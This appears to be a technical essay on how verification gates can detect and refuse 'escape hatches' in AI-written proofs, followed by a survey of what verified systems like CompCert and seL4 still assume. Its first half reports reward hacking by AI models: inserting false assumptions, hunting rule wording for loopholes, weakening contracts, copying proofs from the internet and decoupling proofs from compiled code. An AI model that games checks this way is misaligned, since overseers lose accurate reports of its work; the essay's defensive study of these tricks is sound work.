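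Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. If the score is simply the verifier's verdict, a false assumption earns as much as a proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a score to prevent this. They trained Qwen models with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters, mostly on Dafny programs, and allowed each model up to 20 turns with the verifier per task. An automatic audit checks every submission for changes to the specification and for new escape hatches. The score is

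*s* = Ω + 2*V* − *A* − 3*P*

where Ω is the weighted share of the required obligations that the submission proves. *V* is 1 for a complete and honest proof, *A* is 1 if the submission fails the audit, and *P* is 1 if it contains a new escape hatch. Otherwise they are 0.

A complete proof scores at least 2, and a partial proof with no new escape hatch scores between 0 and 1. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, and a submission with a new escape hatch scores −2 at best, so the model does better to submit nothing than to cheat. On held-out Dafny tasks that required both code and proof, the largest model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% during training.

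In one episode early in that model's training, the task was impossible. Given natural numbers *x* and *y* with *y* − *x* > 2, a routine had to return *z* such that *x* < *z*² < *y*. No such *z* exists when *x* = 4 and *y* = 8, because 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. The program came from a teaching exercise about this contradiction.

The model recognized in a comment that no correct implementation exists for all inputs, added "We use assume to acknowledge this limitation", and assumed a false statement. Dafny reported success. The score would have been 3 based on the verifier alone, but with the audit it was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

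On its next turn, the model reread the list of forbidden constructs and reasoned that it named one form of assumption but didn't explicitly forbid others. It drafted a version with a different form, though it also wrote that people generally consider this unsound. It reached the length limit before submitting anything. Ma and colleagues say their audit looks for unchecked assumptions in general, so the second version would probably have failed too.

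### How often does this happen?

Philipp and AdaCore give no rates. Ma and colleagues' headline figure is that 10% to 45% of submissions on the Dafny tasks failed the audit at the start of training, depending on model size. They describe this as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told to leave alone, so it mostly doesn't measure inserted assumptions.

The audit failure rate also includes what look like mistakes rather than cheating. In one episode that the paper prints in full, the model failed the audit because it rewrote a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop in code it was supposed to leave unchanged. Two turns later, it correctly worked out which invariant was missing but then submitted an almost empty program. Dafny accepted the program because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit rejected it. The model submitted the full proof on the next turn,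 so the almost empty program looks more like a slip than an attempt to cheat.

Audit failures fell to near zero for the largest model. In later runs the model also had to repair bugs in real Python projects, and none of its submissions contained a new escape hatch. Those runs started from a model already trained under the penalty, so they show that training can stop a model from adding escape hatches, not that models avoid them without that training.

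Other reports are mostly qualitative. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls adding assumptions a common form of cheating in model-written Verus proofs. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) found that agents using the proof assistants Rocq and Lean sometimes tried to make the test system record unfinished work as a success. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), the researchers prompted agents never to use `assume` or `admit` and gave them a tool for detecting cheating.

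Some evidence points the other way. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes Axon, a verified compiler written by supervised agents. The paper raises the possibility of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, but reports no evidence of it in the compiler or in the agents' later repairs. Supervision may partly explain this.

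*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports how often a model hacked ordinary coding tasks, where tests, not proofs, decide success. Its countermeasures cut the share of tasks that the model passed by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%, and honest solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures can't be carried over to proofs, but they agree with Ma and colleagues' result that the behaviour responds strongly to what training rewards.

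### Intent, or an objective that rewards acceptance?

An agent that assumes what it couldn't prove and then reports success is not necessarily deceptive. Ma and colleagues' model wrote a comment explaining its assumption right next to it, and the annotations in AdaCore's trial were also in plain view.

*SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild proofs for existing Verus projects, reports a case that involved no escape hatch. In 11 preliminary attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project from the internet and copied its proofs. Copied proofs are useless for measuring whether a model can write proofs, but a gatekeeper would have no reason to reject them, because they are valid and Necula's scheme accepts valid proofs from any source.

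One simple explanation for all of this is that agents look for whatever gets their work accepted, whether that's a real proof, an assumption or somebody else's proof. Philipp similarly concludes that an agent will weaken the question if that is the easier way to pass. The training results also fit this explanation, since escape hatches and altered contracts became rare once agents lost points for them.

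That doesn't rule out a hidden aim, because an agent with one would also avoid escape hatches if using them always lowered its score. Philipp's agent gave a misleading report, whatever the reason, and Ma and colleagues' model seems to have understood the rule's purpose while it searched the wording for a gap. Ma and colleagues audit only the submitted program, citing earlier research in which penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating taught it to hide that reasoning. Neither they nor Philipp nor AdaCore set out to test for intent, for example by checking whether an agent disguises its assumptions when it expects a reviewer.

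A gatekeeper doesn't have to decide whether agents are malicious. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which agents write verified checkers for the output of other programs, doesn't assume that they are, but it still requires a design that holds up if an agent acts like an adversary whose reward is a passing verdict. The strict position assumes only that the gate can't rely on the code's author, and the evidence supports that assumption in either case.

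### Should a gate ban the construct or review it?

Agents tend to use escape hatches where a proof has failed, so the claims they assume are more likely to be false than a random sample of claims about the program. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 1,000 obligations, of which 10 are false because of bugs. The verifier proves 950 of the true ones but fails on the other 40 and on all 10 false ones, since a sound verifier never proves a falsehood. Only 1% of all the obligations are false, but 20% of the failed ones are. An agent that uses an escape hatch for every failed proof therefore hides every bug the verifier could have found.

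The other 40 assumptions would be true, and some might be easy to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* prints a model-written function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The loop returns false at the first number that isn't, so if the loop finishes, all the numbers are below the threshold. The model assumed this after the loop, but a loop invariant would have proved it.

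Using escape hatches to silence failed proofs can hide real bugs, which is a good reason to stop agents from doing it in their own code. Agents seem able to finish proofs without them. Philipp's agents finished the collection without assumed axioms, and AdaCore's agent finished its proof once it had better instructions. But instructions alone aren't enough to enforce the rule, since Philipp's agent overused one construct after another was banned.

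The evidence for banning a construct everywhere is much weaker. Socket code needs an unproved region, and the sine axiom was a sensible way to save work. Ma and colleagues' audit usefully compares each submission with the program the model received, accepting any escape hatch that the benchmark's author had already put there and rejecting new ones. Under such a rule, an agent could still propose the sine axiom, but a person would have to review and add it.

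An agent also needs a way to report that a contract is wrong, as the impossible square-number task shows. No correct program exists for that task, but Ma and colleagues' system gives the model no way to report this. The best honest result available was partial credit for an incomplete proof. Their audit at least stops the model from changing the contract to something achievable. In Philipp's project, the agents wrote the contracts too, so an agent that can neither prove an obligation nor assume it could still weaken the contract until the proof goes through.

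## How can a gate find and refuse every declared escape hatch?

An escape hatch is declared if the author has to write a specific construct to use it, such as `assume` in Dafny, `SPARK_Mode => Off` in SPARK or `sorry` in Lean. A machine can look for these constructs without deciding whether the assumptions behind them are true, so refusing them is much easier than judging them. It still isn't trivial, because a construct can reach the program through a macro or a library, languages gain new constructs, and an agent may weaken the contract so that it needs no escape hatch.

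### Searching the text

The simplest gate searches the source for forbidden words. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a system where a model writes Dafny code and proofs, with up to 20 attempts per task. A text filter rejects code containing `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` or `{:extern}`, and the model gets the offending lines back as feedback.

Such a filter takes minutes to write and stops the most obvious shortcuts. But it only matches text, so it may reject a harmless comment containing the word "assume", or an `{:extern}` that only changes a routine's name in the compiled program. It also accepts any hatch that its author forgot to list, and some are easy to forget, like Dafny's `{:only}`. Philipp's written rule against `pragma Assume` had the same weakness, since his agent switched to a construct that the rule didn't mention.

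Breen and colleagues therefore add a second language model, which checks the file for tricks that can't be expressed as filter rules, such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true. This model can detect tricks nobody anticipated, but it can also be wrong, so its review provides evidence without a guarantee.

### Inspecting the parsed program

A parser turns source text into a tree that separates comments from statements and attaches each attribute to its routine. If the gate runs after the compiler has also resolved names and expanded macros (shorthand that the compiler replaces with longer code), it can find constructs that the author used indirectly. Strelbytska and colleagues built Verus checks that flag assumptions introduced through a macro or under another name.

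The `dafny audit` command lists `assume` statements, declarations marked `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}`, foreign declarations that carry contracts, contracts on routines with no body, and methods that are allowed to run forever. Because the command is meant to document assumptions, it exits normally even when it finds some, so a gate has to check the report. The command can also compare the new report with a saved one and fail if they differ. That suits a project with a few approved assumptions, because any new one changes the report.

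In Rust, the compiler can enforce the ban. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate (Rust's unit of compilation, roughly one library or program) makes the compiler reject `unsafe` blocks and a few related features. Nothing in the source can switch off `forbid`, whereas code further down can switch off the weaker setting, `deny`. A gate should pass the `forbid` setting to the compiler on the command line, so that the ban doesn't depend on the author including the line.

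The setting does not apply to dependencies, because the compiler builds each one as a separate crate with its own settings. The standard library, which almost every Rust program uses, contains a lot of unsafe code. To limit unsafe code in dependencies, a gate has to control which libraries a submission may use, for example with a fixed list of reviewed versions. The setting also does not block Verus' `assume`, because the Rust compiler does not treat it as unsafe code.

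### Comparing the submission with the task

Strelbytska and colleagues check each submission in two steps. The first step parses the task file and the submission, sets aside the proof annotations, and requires the signatures, contracts, specification functions and executable code to be identical. The agent may add lemmas and definitions but can't delete anything. This step ignores the insides of proofs so that the agent can prove things however it likes. The second step checks the insides of the proofs and rejects any trust marker that appears in the submission but not in the task.

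*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* compares contracts with a tree hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes. The checker hashes the text of each leaf in the parsed contract, then computes each larger node's hash from its type and its children's hashes. It rejects the program if a function is missing from the output or its contract has a different hash. Layout changes don't affect the hash. The checker also rejects a contract that says the same thing in different words, which is a sensible default because deciding whether two contracts are equivalent can require a separate proof.

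In that project, changing the contract was the most common form of cheating, ahead of adding assumptions. In one example, the model moved all the postconditions into the preconditions, so the lemma guaranteed only what its callers had already established. A comparison of contracts must therefore treat the two kinds of clause differently, because an extra postcondition makes a contract stronger but an extra precondition makes it weaker. The check in *AxDafny* requires all the original clauses to remain but allows additions, which is safe only for postconditions. The final scoring on the paper's own benchmark also requires the supplied specification to be unmodified, which rules out added preconditions.

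Another model put an endless loop just before a routine's return statement. The routine never returns, so its postcondition holds trivially. Verus now prevents this by requiring a termination argument for every loop. When the researchers updated their collection of verified programs to the new release, it shrank from 7.7 million to 6.9 million, although the release also changed other things.

The filter matters so much there because the programs in this collection train the next model, so every cheat that gets through becomes an example to imitate. The researchers warn that without the filter their models would cheat more and more. They don't report a run without it, but the reward scheme of Ma and colleagues is based on the same concern.

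### Freezing the specification

A gate can avoid most of this comparison by never letting the agent edit the specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a file with holes where the code and proofs should go, and returns only the text for the holes. A script checks this text for known bypasses, inserts it into the original file and runs the verifier. Strelbytska and colleagues, who tested eleven models, similarly accept only the body of one proof and attach it to a problem statement that the model can't edit.

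Checking the pieces separately can miss what they do in combination. For example, Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that two pieces could together comment out the specification between them, though they never saw a model try it. A gate can rule this out by parsing the assembled file and confirming that the whole specification is still there.

They also read five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, about a hundred programs in total, and found no cheating that their checks had missed. With a sample of that size, the true rate of missed cheating could be as high as about 3%. They also found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals, and freezing a specification preserves such mistakes.

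Some of these mistakes make the task impossible, as in Ma and colleagues' square-number exercise. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, let the agent prove that this has happened. *Vero* is a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications, translated from real software. The agent either writes both code and proofs or proves things about code it is given. Each specification *S* is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so an agent that thinks no implementation can satisfy it may submit a proof of

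¬∃ *impl*. *S*(*impl*)

For the square-number exercise, the inputs 4 and 8 would be enough for such a proof. The benchmark also accepts a proof that several specifications contradict each other, or that the supplied code violates them. Because an objection needs a machine-checked proof, an agent can't use one to avoid a task that is merely hard. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

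Strelbytska and colleagues leave the same decision to a second model. In one case, an agent claimed that a leader-election protocol could have two leaders and gave a ten-step example. The second model traced the steps, found that the protocol didn't allow the first, and rejected the claim. The agent then proved the property it had called false. The correct verdict depended on how carefully the second model checked the example.

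These checks don't help if the agent can edit the checker or merge its own work. Strelbytska and colleagues run the agent, the reviewer and the gatekeeper under three separate accounts on the machine, and only the gatekeeper's account can change the main copy of the code. The agent submits requests through a short list of permitted commands. A signed log records every verdict, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so the gatekeeper can detect a deleted entry.

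### Tracing a theorem to its axioms

Lean allows a stronger method. It stores each finished proof as a complete object that refers to every lemma it uses. The command `#print axioms` follows these references recursively and lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those from imported libraries. A `sorry` anywhere in this chain appears as `sorryAx`. The stored object uses the same axioms however the author wrote the proof or hid part of it.

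Lean has three standard axioms, and an ordinary proof needs no others:

- `propext` says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a construction treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. Proof by cases on whether a statement is true or false depends on it.

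A gate can accept a theorem *T* only if

axioms(*T*) ⊆ {`propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice`}

whereas a gate with a list *F* of forbidden constructs accepts a program *P* if

constructs(*P*) ∩ *F* = ∅

Omissions are easier to notice in the first gate's permitted list than in the second gate's forbidden list, *F*. When the first gate rejects a valid proof because a legitimate axiom is missing from its list, the proof's author complains, whereas nobody finds out when the second gate accepts a construct missing from *F*. A forbidden list also can't name every axiom, because authors can declare axioms under any name. Ma and colleagues' model searched the wording for a gap, but an agent would gain nothing from doing that with a permitted list.

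*Vero* combines this list with two other layers. The first copies only the agent's text from the marked regions into a fresh copy of the project, which discards any edits elsewhere. The second compares each theorem's axioms with the three standard ones. A project's curator can permit an additional axiom for that project, and the published benchmark records the exception.

### What a strict list costs

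Ye and colleagues tested four model configurations in two modes, producing 21,640 results. The axiom check rejected 368 of them, a little under 2%. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected results came from four projects that involve large finite tables or ranges.

The main cause was `native_decide`, a built-in Lean tactic. It proves a statement that a computation can settle, such as one about every number below 58, by compiling the computation and running it. The ordinary version, `decide`, has the proof kernel run the computation step by step, which can be very slow. `native_decide` is faster because the kernel accepts the compiled program's answer without checking it, and Lean records this assumption as an axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

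One of the four projects encodes data in an alphabet of 58 symbols. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, used `native_decide` to prove that converting any of the 58 values to a symbol and back returns the original value. The statement is true, and Ye and colleagues agree that the tactic is legitimate Lean. But the grader rejected 28 of the project's 53 specifications because their proofs relied on `native_decide`, and accepted the other 25. The strict list alone therefore kept this run from completing the project. If the list had included the compiler axiom, the model would apparently have finished 28 of the 43 projects in that mode instead of 27.

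Other runs proved at least 17 of the same 28 specifications without the tactic, using kernel-checked proofs, although some of those runs were about different code. The strict list therefore sometimes causes extra work rather than lost results. *Vero*'s breakdown of failures also counts rejected shortcuts as cheating, which seems harsh when so many of them are standard proofs of true statements.

A reasonable gate could refuse the compiler axiom by default and let a person permit it for particular lookup tables, as *Vero*'s curators can. A false theorem is worse than a translation error because it can be used to prove anything, while a translation error damages only the programs it affects. The compiler is also much larger than the kernel, and it applies attributes such as `implemented_by`. If `native_decide` relies on code swapped in that way, an unproved substitution becomes a premise of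 the theorem. Still, one could argue that trusting the compiler with a table of 58 entries adds little, since it already belongs to the trusted computing base. Ye and colleagues also object that these proofs don't extend beyond the finite range they check, but that hardly matters if the specification covers only that range.

### Hatches that leave no axiom

Some constructs separate what a theorem seems to say from what the program does, without adding an axiom. *Vero*'s third layer looks for these.

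The most serious case came up while Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark. A submission for a shortest-path library defined the path cost in its proofs as whatever answer was correct under the specification, so the proofs held by definition. It then used `implemented_by` to make the compiled program run a real algorithm instead. This program gave the same answers as the reference on 20,440 generated graphs. It may well have been correct, but the proofs did not cover it, and no amount of testing and no stronger specification would have revealed that. The grader now fails any submission that has `implemented_by` anywhere in the agent's implementation files.

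A second group of cases involves notation. Lean lets authors define what a symbol such as ≤ means for a given type. If a definition ignores both numbers and always returns true, every specification that uses the symbol becomes easy to prove. The grader flags definitions that have constant bodies and definitions that take priority over the standard library's. It automatically rejects a definition with both features and sends a definition with only one to a language model for a decision.

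The rule against `implemented_by` is as strict as the axiom list, because the attribute has no legitimate use in those files. The notation check is less strict, because authors often define notation for good reasons, and whether a definition is misleading depends on what the specification's readers expect the symbol to mean.

### Warnings about contradictory assumptions

Dafny and Verus pass their proof obligations to an automatic solver and don't produce a Lean-style report of axioms. But Dafny can work out which facts a proof needed, and its developers have used this since 2023 to detect contradictions.

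To prove a goal *G* from assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, Dafny asks the solver whether

*A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ ∧ ¬*G*

can ever be true. If it can't, the goal follows. The solver can also return a subset of these statements that is already impossible on its own. If ¬*G* isn't in the subset, then the assumptions contradict each other and the proof never used the goal, so any other goal would have gone through as well. Dafny then gives a warning.

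The developers' example is a search routine whose contract, like that of the earlier random-number generator, cannot be met for some inputs. When a caller passes such inputs, Dafny proves a false claim, and the warning points to that claim. For the random-number generator, the analysis should warn in the caller that passes an empty array. It would find nothing wrong in `Pick` itself, whose assumptions are consistent as long as the array might contain something.

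A related option reports assumptions that no proof needed, and the log lists statements that could change without affecting any proof. When Dafny checked a binary search only for run-time errors, the list included every `return` statement, because the contract didn't specify what the search should return. Such a list is one of the few automatic signs that a specification covers less than its author thinks.

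The analysis added around 30% to verification time in the developers' experiments. The solver's subset isn't always the smallest possible, so it may include ¬*G* needlessly, which makes Dafny miss a contradiction. Dafny also warns about code that is unreachable on purpose. An assumption can be false without contradicting anything. For example, `assume a.Length > 0` is consistent with the rest of its routine and would produce no warning, so this analysis can supplement a ban on `assume` but can't replace one.

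A specification can also contain a contradiction that no construct marks. In the leader-election case from Strelbytska and colleagues, the proof was complete and used no escape hatch, but the published protocol required the set of messages to equal two different values at once. As a result, no node in a cluster of two or more could stand for election, and the guarantee of at most one leader held because there was never a leader.

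### Checking the proof again

An axiom report comes from the same Lean process that handled the submission. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file, so a cautious gate doesn't rely on that process for the final verdict. It saves the finished proofs and has the kernel recheck them all in a clean process. A tool called lean4checker does this. Anything that entered the record without a proper check fails the recheck.

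Replaying the proofs with the same kernel would repeat any fault in that kernel, and researchers have occasionally found such faults. If an independent kernel also checks the proofs, a false proof gets through only if both kernels wrongly accept it. Lean has several independent kernels, including Lean4Lean, written in Lean, and nanoda, written in Rust. They are practical because a kernel is small and the stored proof already contains every step. As in Necula's scheme, the second program only has to check the proof, not find it.

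The solvers behind Dafny, Verus and SPARK normally return a verdict without a proof that a small checker could verify. A gate can rerun the verifier on its own machine to guard against a faked log, or try another solver to guard against a bug in the first. Either way, it still depends on the verifier translating the program into logic correctly.

Rechecking confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated. A shortest-path cost defined as the right answer would pass every kernel.

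### How nearly can a machine enforce the ban?

A machine can almost fully enforce a ban that covers only declared hatches in the submitted code. In Lean, a permitted-axiom list combined with an independent recheck excludes `sorry` and invented axioms unless both kernels share a fault. The gate needs a separate rule to refuse attributes that replace compiled code. In Rust, the compiler enforces the ban on `unsafe` within the crate.

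For Dafny, Verus and SPARK, the gate has to recognise the constructs one by one. Each version of a language has a finite number of them, so the gate could use a permitted list here too, accepting only the kinds of statement and attribute that somebody has reviewed. The list would need a review at each upgrade. Strelbytska and colleagues already pin one release of Verus because the accepted syntax changes between releases. None of the projects above uses such a list for a whole language, so nobody knows how many legitimate programs it would reject.

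It is hard to write a mechanical rule that catches a legal definition which makes the specification mean less than it appears to. If people write the specification and every definition it uses, and the gate freezes all of them, an agent has very little opportunity to introduce such a definition. If the agent also writes the specification, as in Philipp's project, no list of forbidden constructs will detect the problem.

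The methods also differ in how much code they cover. Lean's axiom report includes axioms from every library a theorem uses, so a gate built on it bans unproved axioms in libraries too, even if nobody intended that. But the report covers only theorems. Lean's file-reading routines are declared in Lean but implemented in C, and they are not axioms. A program that calls them can pass with only the three standard axioms, because nobody has stated a theorem about what the C code does.

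## Which parts of a real system cannot be proved from inside the program?

A Lean program that reads a file still depends on C code, an operating system and a disk, even if it contains no escape hatch. Nobody has proved in Lean that any of these work. Somebody could prove that the C code works, given enough time and a formal description of C, but nobody could prove that the disk will, because it is a physical object and may break.

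A program proof is stated in terms of a language's semantics, the mathematical definition of what each statement does to variables and memory. A proof of any claim that fits those terms, such as "The array is in order when the routine returns", is conceivable, though it may be hard. "This number is the temperature of the room" doesn't fit, because the semantics don't describe the room. Claims about foreign code fall in between. Dafny's semantics don't cover C, so no proof inside a Dafny program can establish that a C routine leaves the rest of memory alone. But someone could prove that claim using C's own semantics, then prove that the two languages' semantics fit together.

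A gatekeeper has a practical reason to separate things that nobody has proved yet from things that cannot be proved at all, since more work can shorten only the first list.

### One sensor register

Processors often communicate with devices through memory-mapped registers. A program reads and writes these addresses as if they were memory, but they connect to a device. Suppose a temperature sensor puts its latest reading, a whole number from 0 to 4095, at one such address. A simplified SPARK declaration might look like this:

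```
type Reading is range 0 .. 4095 with Size => 16;

Sensor : Reading with Address => To_Address (16#4000_1000#);
```

This code contains none of the escape hatches described so far. But the program never writes to `Sensor`, so GNATprove assumes its value stays the same and can prove the assertion below.

```
First  := Sensor;
Second := Sensor;
pragma Assert (First = Second);
```

If the sensor takes a new reading between the first two lines, the assertion is false. The programmer should have marked the variable `Volatile` and `Async_Writers`, so that GNATprove assumes something outside the program can change it. GNATprove can't check that the programmer chose the right marks, because it has no information about what is connected to an address.

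The compiler must also respect the marks. Otherwise, it might replace the second read with a copy of the first to save time. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, treats volatile accesses as events that a compiled program must reproduce in order (Monniaux and Six, 2021, *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*).

The reading can also be out of range. The register is 16 bits wide, so it can hold any number up to 65,535, and a loose wire might make every bit read as 1. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* reproduces GNATprove's official list of assumptions as of May 2024, which includes the assumption that a value read from such an address is valid for its type. If the program uses the reading as an index into a table of 4,096 entries, and the reading's type allows only valid indexes, GNATprove will prove that the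 index is in range. That proof does not hold if a loose wire makes the register read 65,535.

Ada has a run-time test for this, `Sensor'Valid`, but GNATprove assumes that the test always returns true. It therefore treats the code that handles a broken sensor as unreachable and accepts any claim inside it, just as it would after `assume false`. The author can avoid the problem by reading the register as a type that has no invalid values and then testing the number:

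```
type Word is mod 2**16;

Sensor : Word with Volatile, Async_Writers,
                   Address => To_Address (16#4000_1000#);
...
W := Sensor;
if W <= 4095 then
   R := Reading (W);
else
   Sensor_Failed := True;
end if;
```

Every 16-bit pattern is a legal `Word`, so the validity assumption is now trivially true, and GNATprove has to verify both branches.

Finally, the reading has to correspond to the real temperature. Suppose the data sheet gives the temperature in degrees Celsius as the reading divided by 16, minus 40, so that 1,040 means 25 °C. A contract can require the program to apply this formula, and GNATprove can prove that it does. The proof would be the same if the sensor were stuck at 1,040 or the data sheet had a misprint. The program could compare the reading with that of a second sensor, but it would then depend on the two sensors not failing in the same way. Careful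 programming got rid of the validity problem, but it can't remove the program's dependence on the device working as documented.

A device can also link registers, so that writing to a control register sets a bit in a status register at a different address. GNATprove ignores such links between objects at fixed numeric addresses. After `Status := 0; Control := 1;` it would still treat `Status` as 0, unless the author has marked `Status` as changeable from outside the program.

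### Assumptions that no keyword announces

GNATprove's list has 34 entries. Thirteen apply generally, 14 apply to programs that mix SPARK with other code, four apply when people analyse a program in parts, and three concern compilers other than GNAT. According to the first entry, someone should review every `pragma Assume` and every justified message. A gate would search for these hatches, but most of the other entries have no keyword it could search for.

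GNATprove always warns about a few entries. It warns about a numeric address like the sensor's, and about a call to a routine that is outside the current analysis and whose declaration doesn't specify which global variables it changes or whether it terminates. GNATprove usually assumes that such a routine changes no global variables and does terminate. A gate could treat these warnings as escape hatches, but refusing the address warning would rule out every program that reads a device in this way, including the repaired sensor code, whose address is still a number.

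GNATprove issues no message about running out of memory. For example, a recursive function can add up the numbers from 1 to *n* by adding *n* to the sum for *n* − 1, and GNATprove can prove that it terminates with the right answer. If each call needs 48 bytes of stack, a million nested calls need 48 megabytes, and many systems give a program only 8. On those systems the function crashes, although every proof about it is valid. According to the list, somebody has to work out suitable stack and heap sizes independently.

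The longest entry covers unanalysed routines. These include routines with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which a gate can find, and any routine whose body nobody gave to GNATprove, which nothing in the code marks. Besides meeting its written contract, such a routine must initialise its outputs, raise no undeclared exceptions, and create no hidden aliases for the caller's variables. If it is a function, it must always return. Another entry requires that an ordinary function's result not depend on where its arguments are in memory. If it did, the same call could give different answers on different runs.

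Unproved code can also invalidate the proof of a routine that it calls. GNATprove proves a SPARK routine on the assumption that its precondition holds. It checks that assumption when another SPARK routine makes the call, but nothing checks it when C code does. Even a package that the program never calls can invalidate a proof, because it may run start-up code before the main program begins. The list requires such code to finish normally and not to change other packages' variables.

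One requirement on the list can be broken even when the verifier has checked every line of the program. Suppose function `F` returns whatever `G` returns, `G` returns whatever `F` returns, and both contracts specify a result of 7. Each function meets its contract if the other does, but they call each other forever, so neither returns. GNATprove can detect this circle if it analyses both functions together. The list therefore requires people to analyse mutually dependent units in a single run. If someone analyses them separately, each run may succeed, so a gate has to control how the verifier runs as well as what the code contains.

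SPARK's developers publish the assumptions behind GNATprove's proofs, which makes the tool look worse than those whose assumptions nobody has written down. ISO/IEC's *Draft SPARK Annex* (2011) warns that claims of soundness always rest on assumptions, and advises readers to check them for the particular language, compiler and machine.

### Foreign libraries

As with the random-number generator, a false contract on a foreign routine can undermine the proofs of all its callers. AdaCore (2014) proposed that the SPARK tools report such unchecked assumptions so that people can check them by other means, such as testing.

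A proof of the C code would be better, but it would have to connect with the proof of the code that calls it. Values pass between the two according to the application binary interface (ABI), a set of conventions about matters such as which register holds each argument. Suppose a routine receives a 32-bit array index in a 64-bit register. If its compiler assumes that the upper 32 bits are zero, the compiled routine can use the whole register as the index. If the caller's compiler leaves old data in the upper half, an index of 5 may arrive as

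2³² + 5 = 4,294,967,301

A program that combines code from two compilers can fail even if each compiler translated its own code correctly. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes this danger for CompCert. CompCert's correctness theorem covers a program that starts at its main function, but not calls from functions that another compiler translated. CompCert's manual lists differences from other compilers' ABIs, but people had to identify them by their own analysis because nobody has formalised the other ABIs.

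Two proofs can also fail to connect because they start from different definitions of the same language. The operating system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs about its C code. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, argued that compiling it with the verified compiler CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof, because CompCert's proofs use a different logic and he couldn't be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. These problems are hard, but they concern formal objects, so nothing in principle prevents a proof.

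### Runtime code

The same reasoning applies to runtime code, which is also software. CompCert's proof assumes almost nothing about the C standard library, because it treats each library call as an event that the compiled program must reproduce. The exceptions are the two routines that allocate and free memory. The proof assumes that the allocation routine, `malloc`, always succeeds, but a real `malloc` returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and careful programs test for this. Under CompCert's assumption, an optimisation that deleted the test as unnecessary could be formally correct. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that deletes it. A variant called CompCertS removed the assumption, which required a large extension of the compiler.

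Whether people prove an operation correct or trust it can depend on where it is implemented. If a processor has a division instruction, CompCert's proof relies on it being correct. If the processor has none and the program calls a division routine in the runtime library, the proof relies on that routine instead. But if CompCert generates the steps of the division itself, its developers have to prove them correct. Monniaux and Boulmé find this somewhat paradoxical, though they suggest as a justification that hardware and established libraries have probably had much more testing than new code inside a compiler.

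Another option is to design a language that hardly needs a runtime. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for low-level code such as device drivers, which operate hardware for the operating system. Pancake fixes all memory in advance and has no equivalent of `malloc`. Its compiler also calculates the largest stack a program can need, provided that a routine calls itself only as its last step. The developers have proved that a stack of this size is enough. Pancake's users therefore don't have to assume that the stack won't overflow, as GNATprove's users do, but they give up most recursion and all dynamic allocation.

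### What verified systems still trust

CompCert, a C compiler with a strong correctness theorem, still relies on several unproved parts. Its developers proved that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program that has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. They wrote most of CompCert in the proof assistant Coq, so they trust Coq's proof kernel, the tool that translates the Coq code into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler. Parts of the stage that reads C text are unproved, as is the last stage, which expands some instructions into sequences and prints the assembly code. A separate assembler and linker, which the theorem does not cover, then produce the machine code.

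CompCert's last stage is unproved partly because of how the proof describes memory. In CompCert's model, each variable has its own block of memory, and a pointer consists of a block and a position within it. A real processor has a single row of addresses, and a program makes room for a routine's variables by subtracting from a number called the stack pointer. That subtraction is hard to express in CompCert's model. Researchers have extended the proof down to the single row of addresses for one family of processors, but the main version of CompCert hasn't adopted their work. Some of the same researchers later built a verified assembler for that family.

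CakeML, a functional programming language with a verified compiler, avoids the OCaml step. Its developers applied the compiler to itself, producing machine code for the compiler that is proved correct (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020, *QED at Large*). The proofs extend to detailed models of the instruction sets of real processors. The developers still have to trust the processor and HOL4, the proof assistant they used.

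Researchers have repeatedly moved the boundary between what is proved and what is assumed in seL4. In 2009, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C match an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. An automatic tool has since verified the compiler's output for kernels built with moderate optimisation, so the compiler and linker no longer need to be trusted for those builds. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the correctness of about 340 lines of ARM assembly as an assumption. This code mainly handles kernel entry and exit and direct hardware access.

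The seL4 developers say they left the assembly, boot and cache code out of the proof to fit the resources of a research project, and that in theory people could prove all of it. Other groups have already verified code of this kind. The forum post *Which code is verified?* explains that every C function in the verified build has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called, and that the proof fails if anything is missing.

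Code in the kernel generally cannot enforce the assumption about direct memory access (DMA). DMA lets a device write to memory without going through the processor, so a network card with the wrong instructions could overwrite the kernel. The system's designer has to either add hardware that restricts the card or trust the card and its driver.

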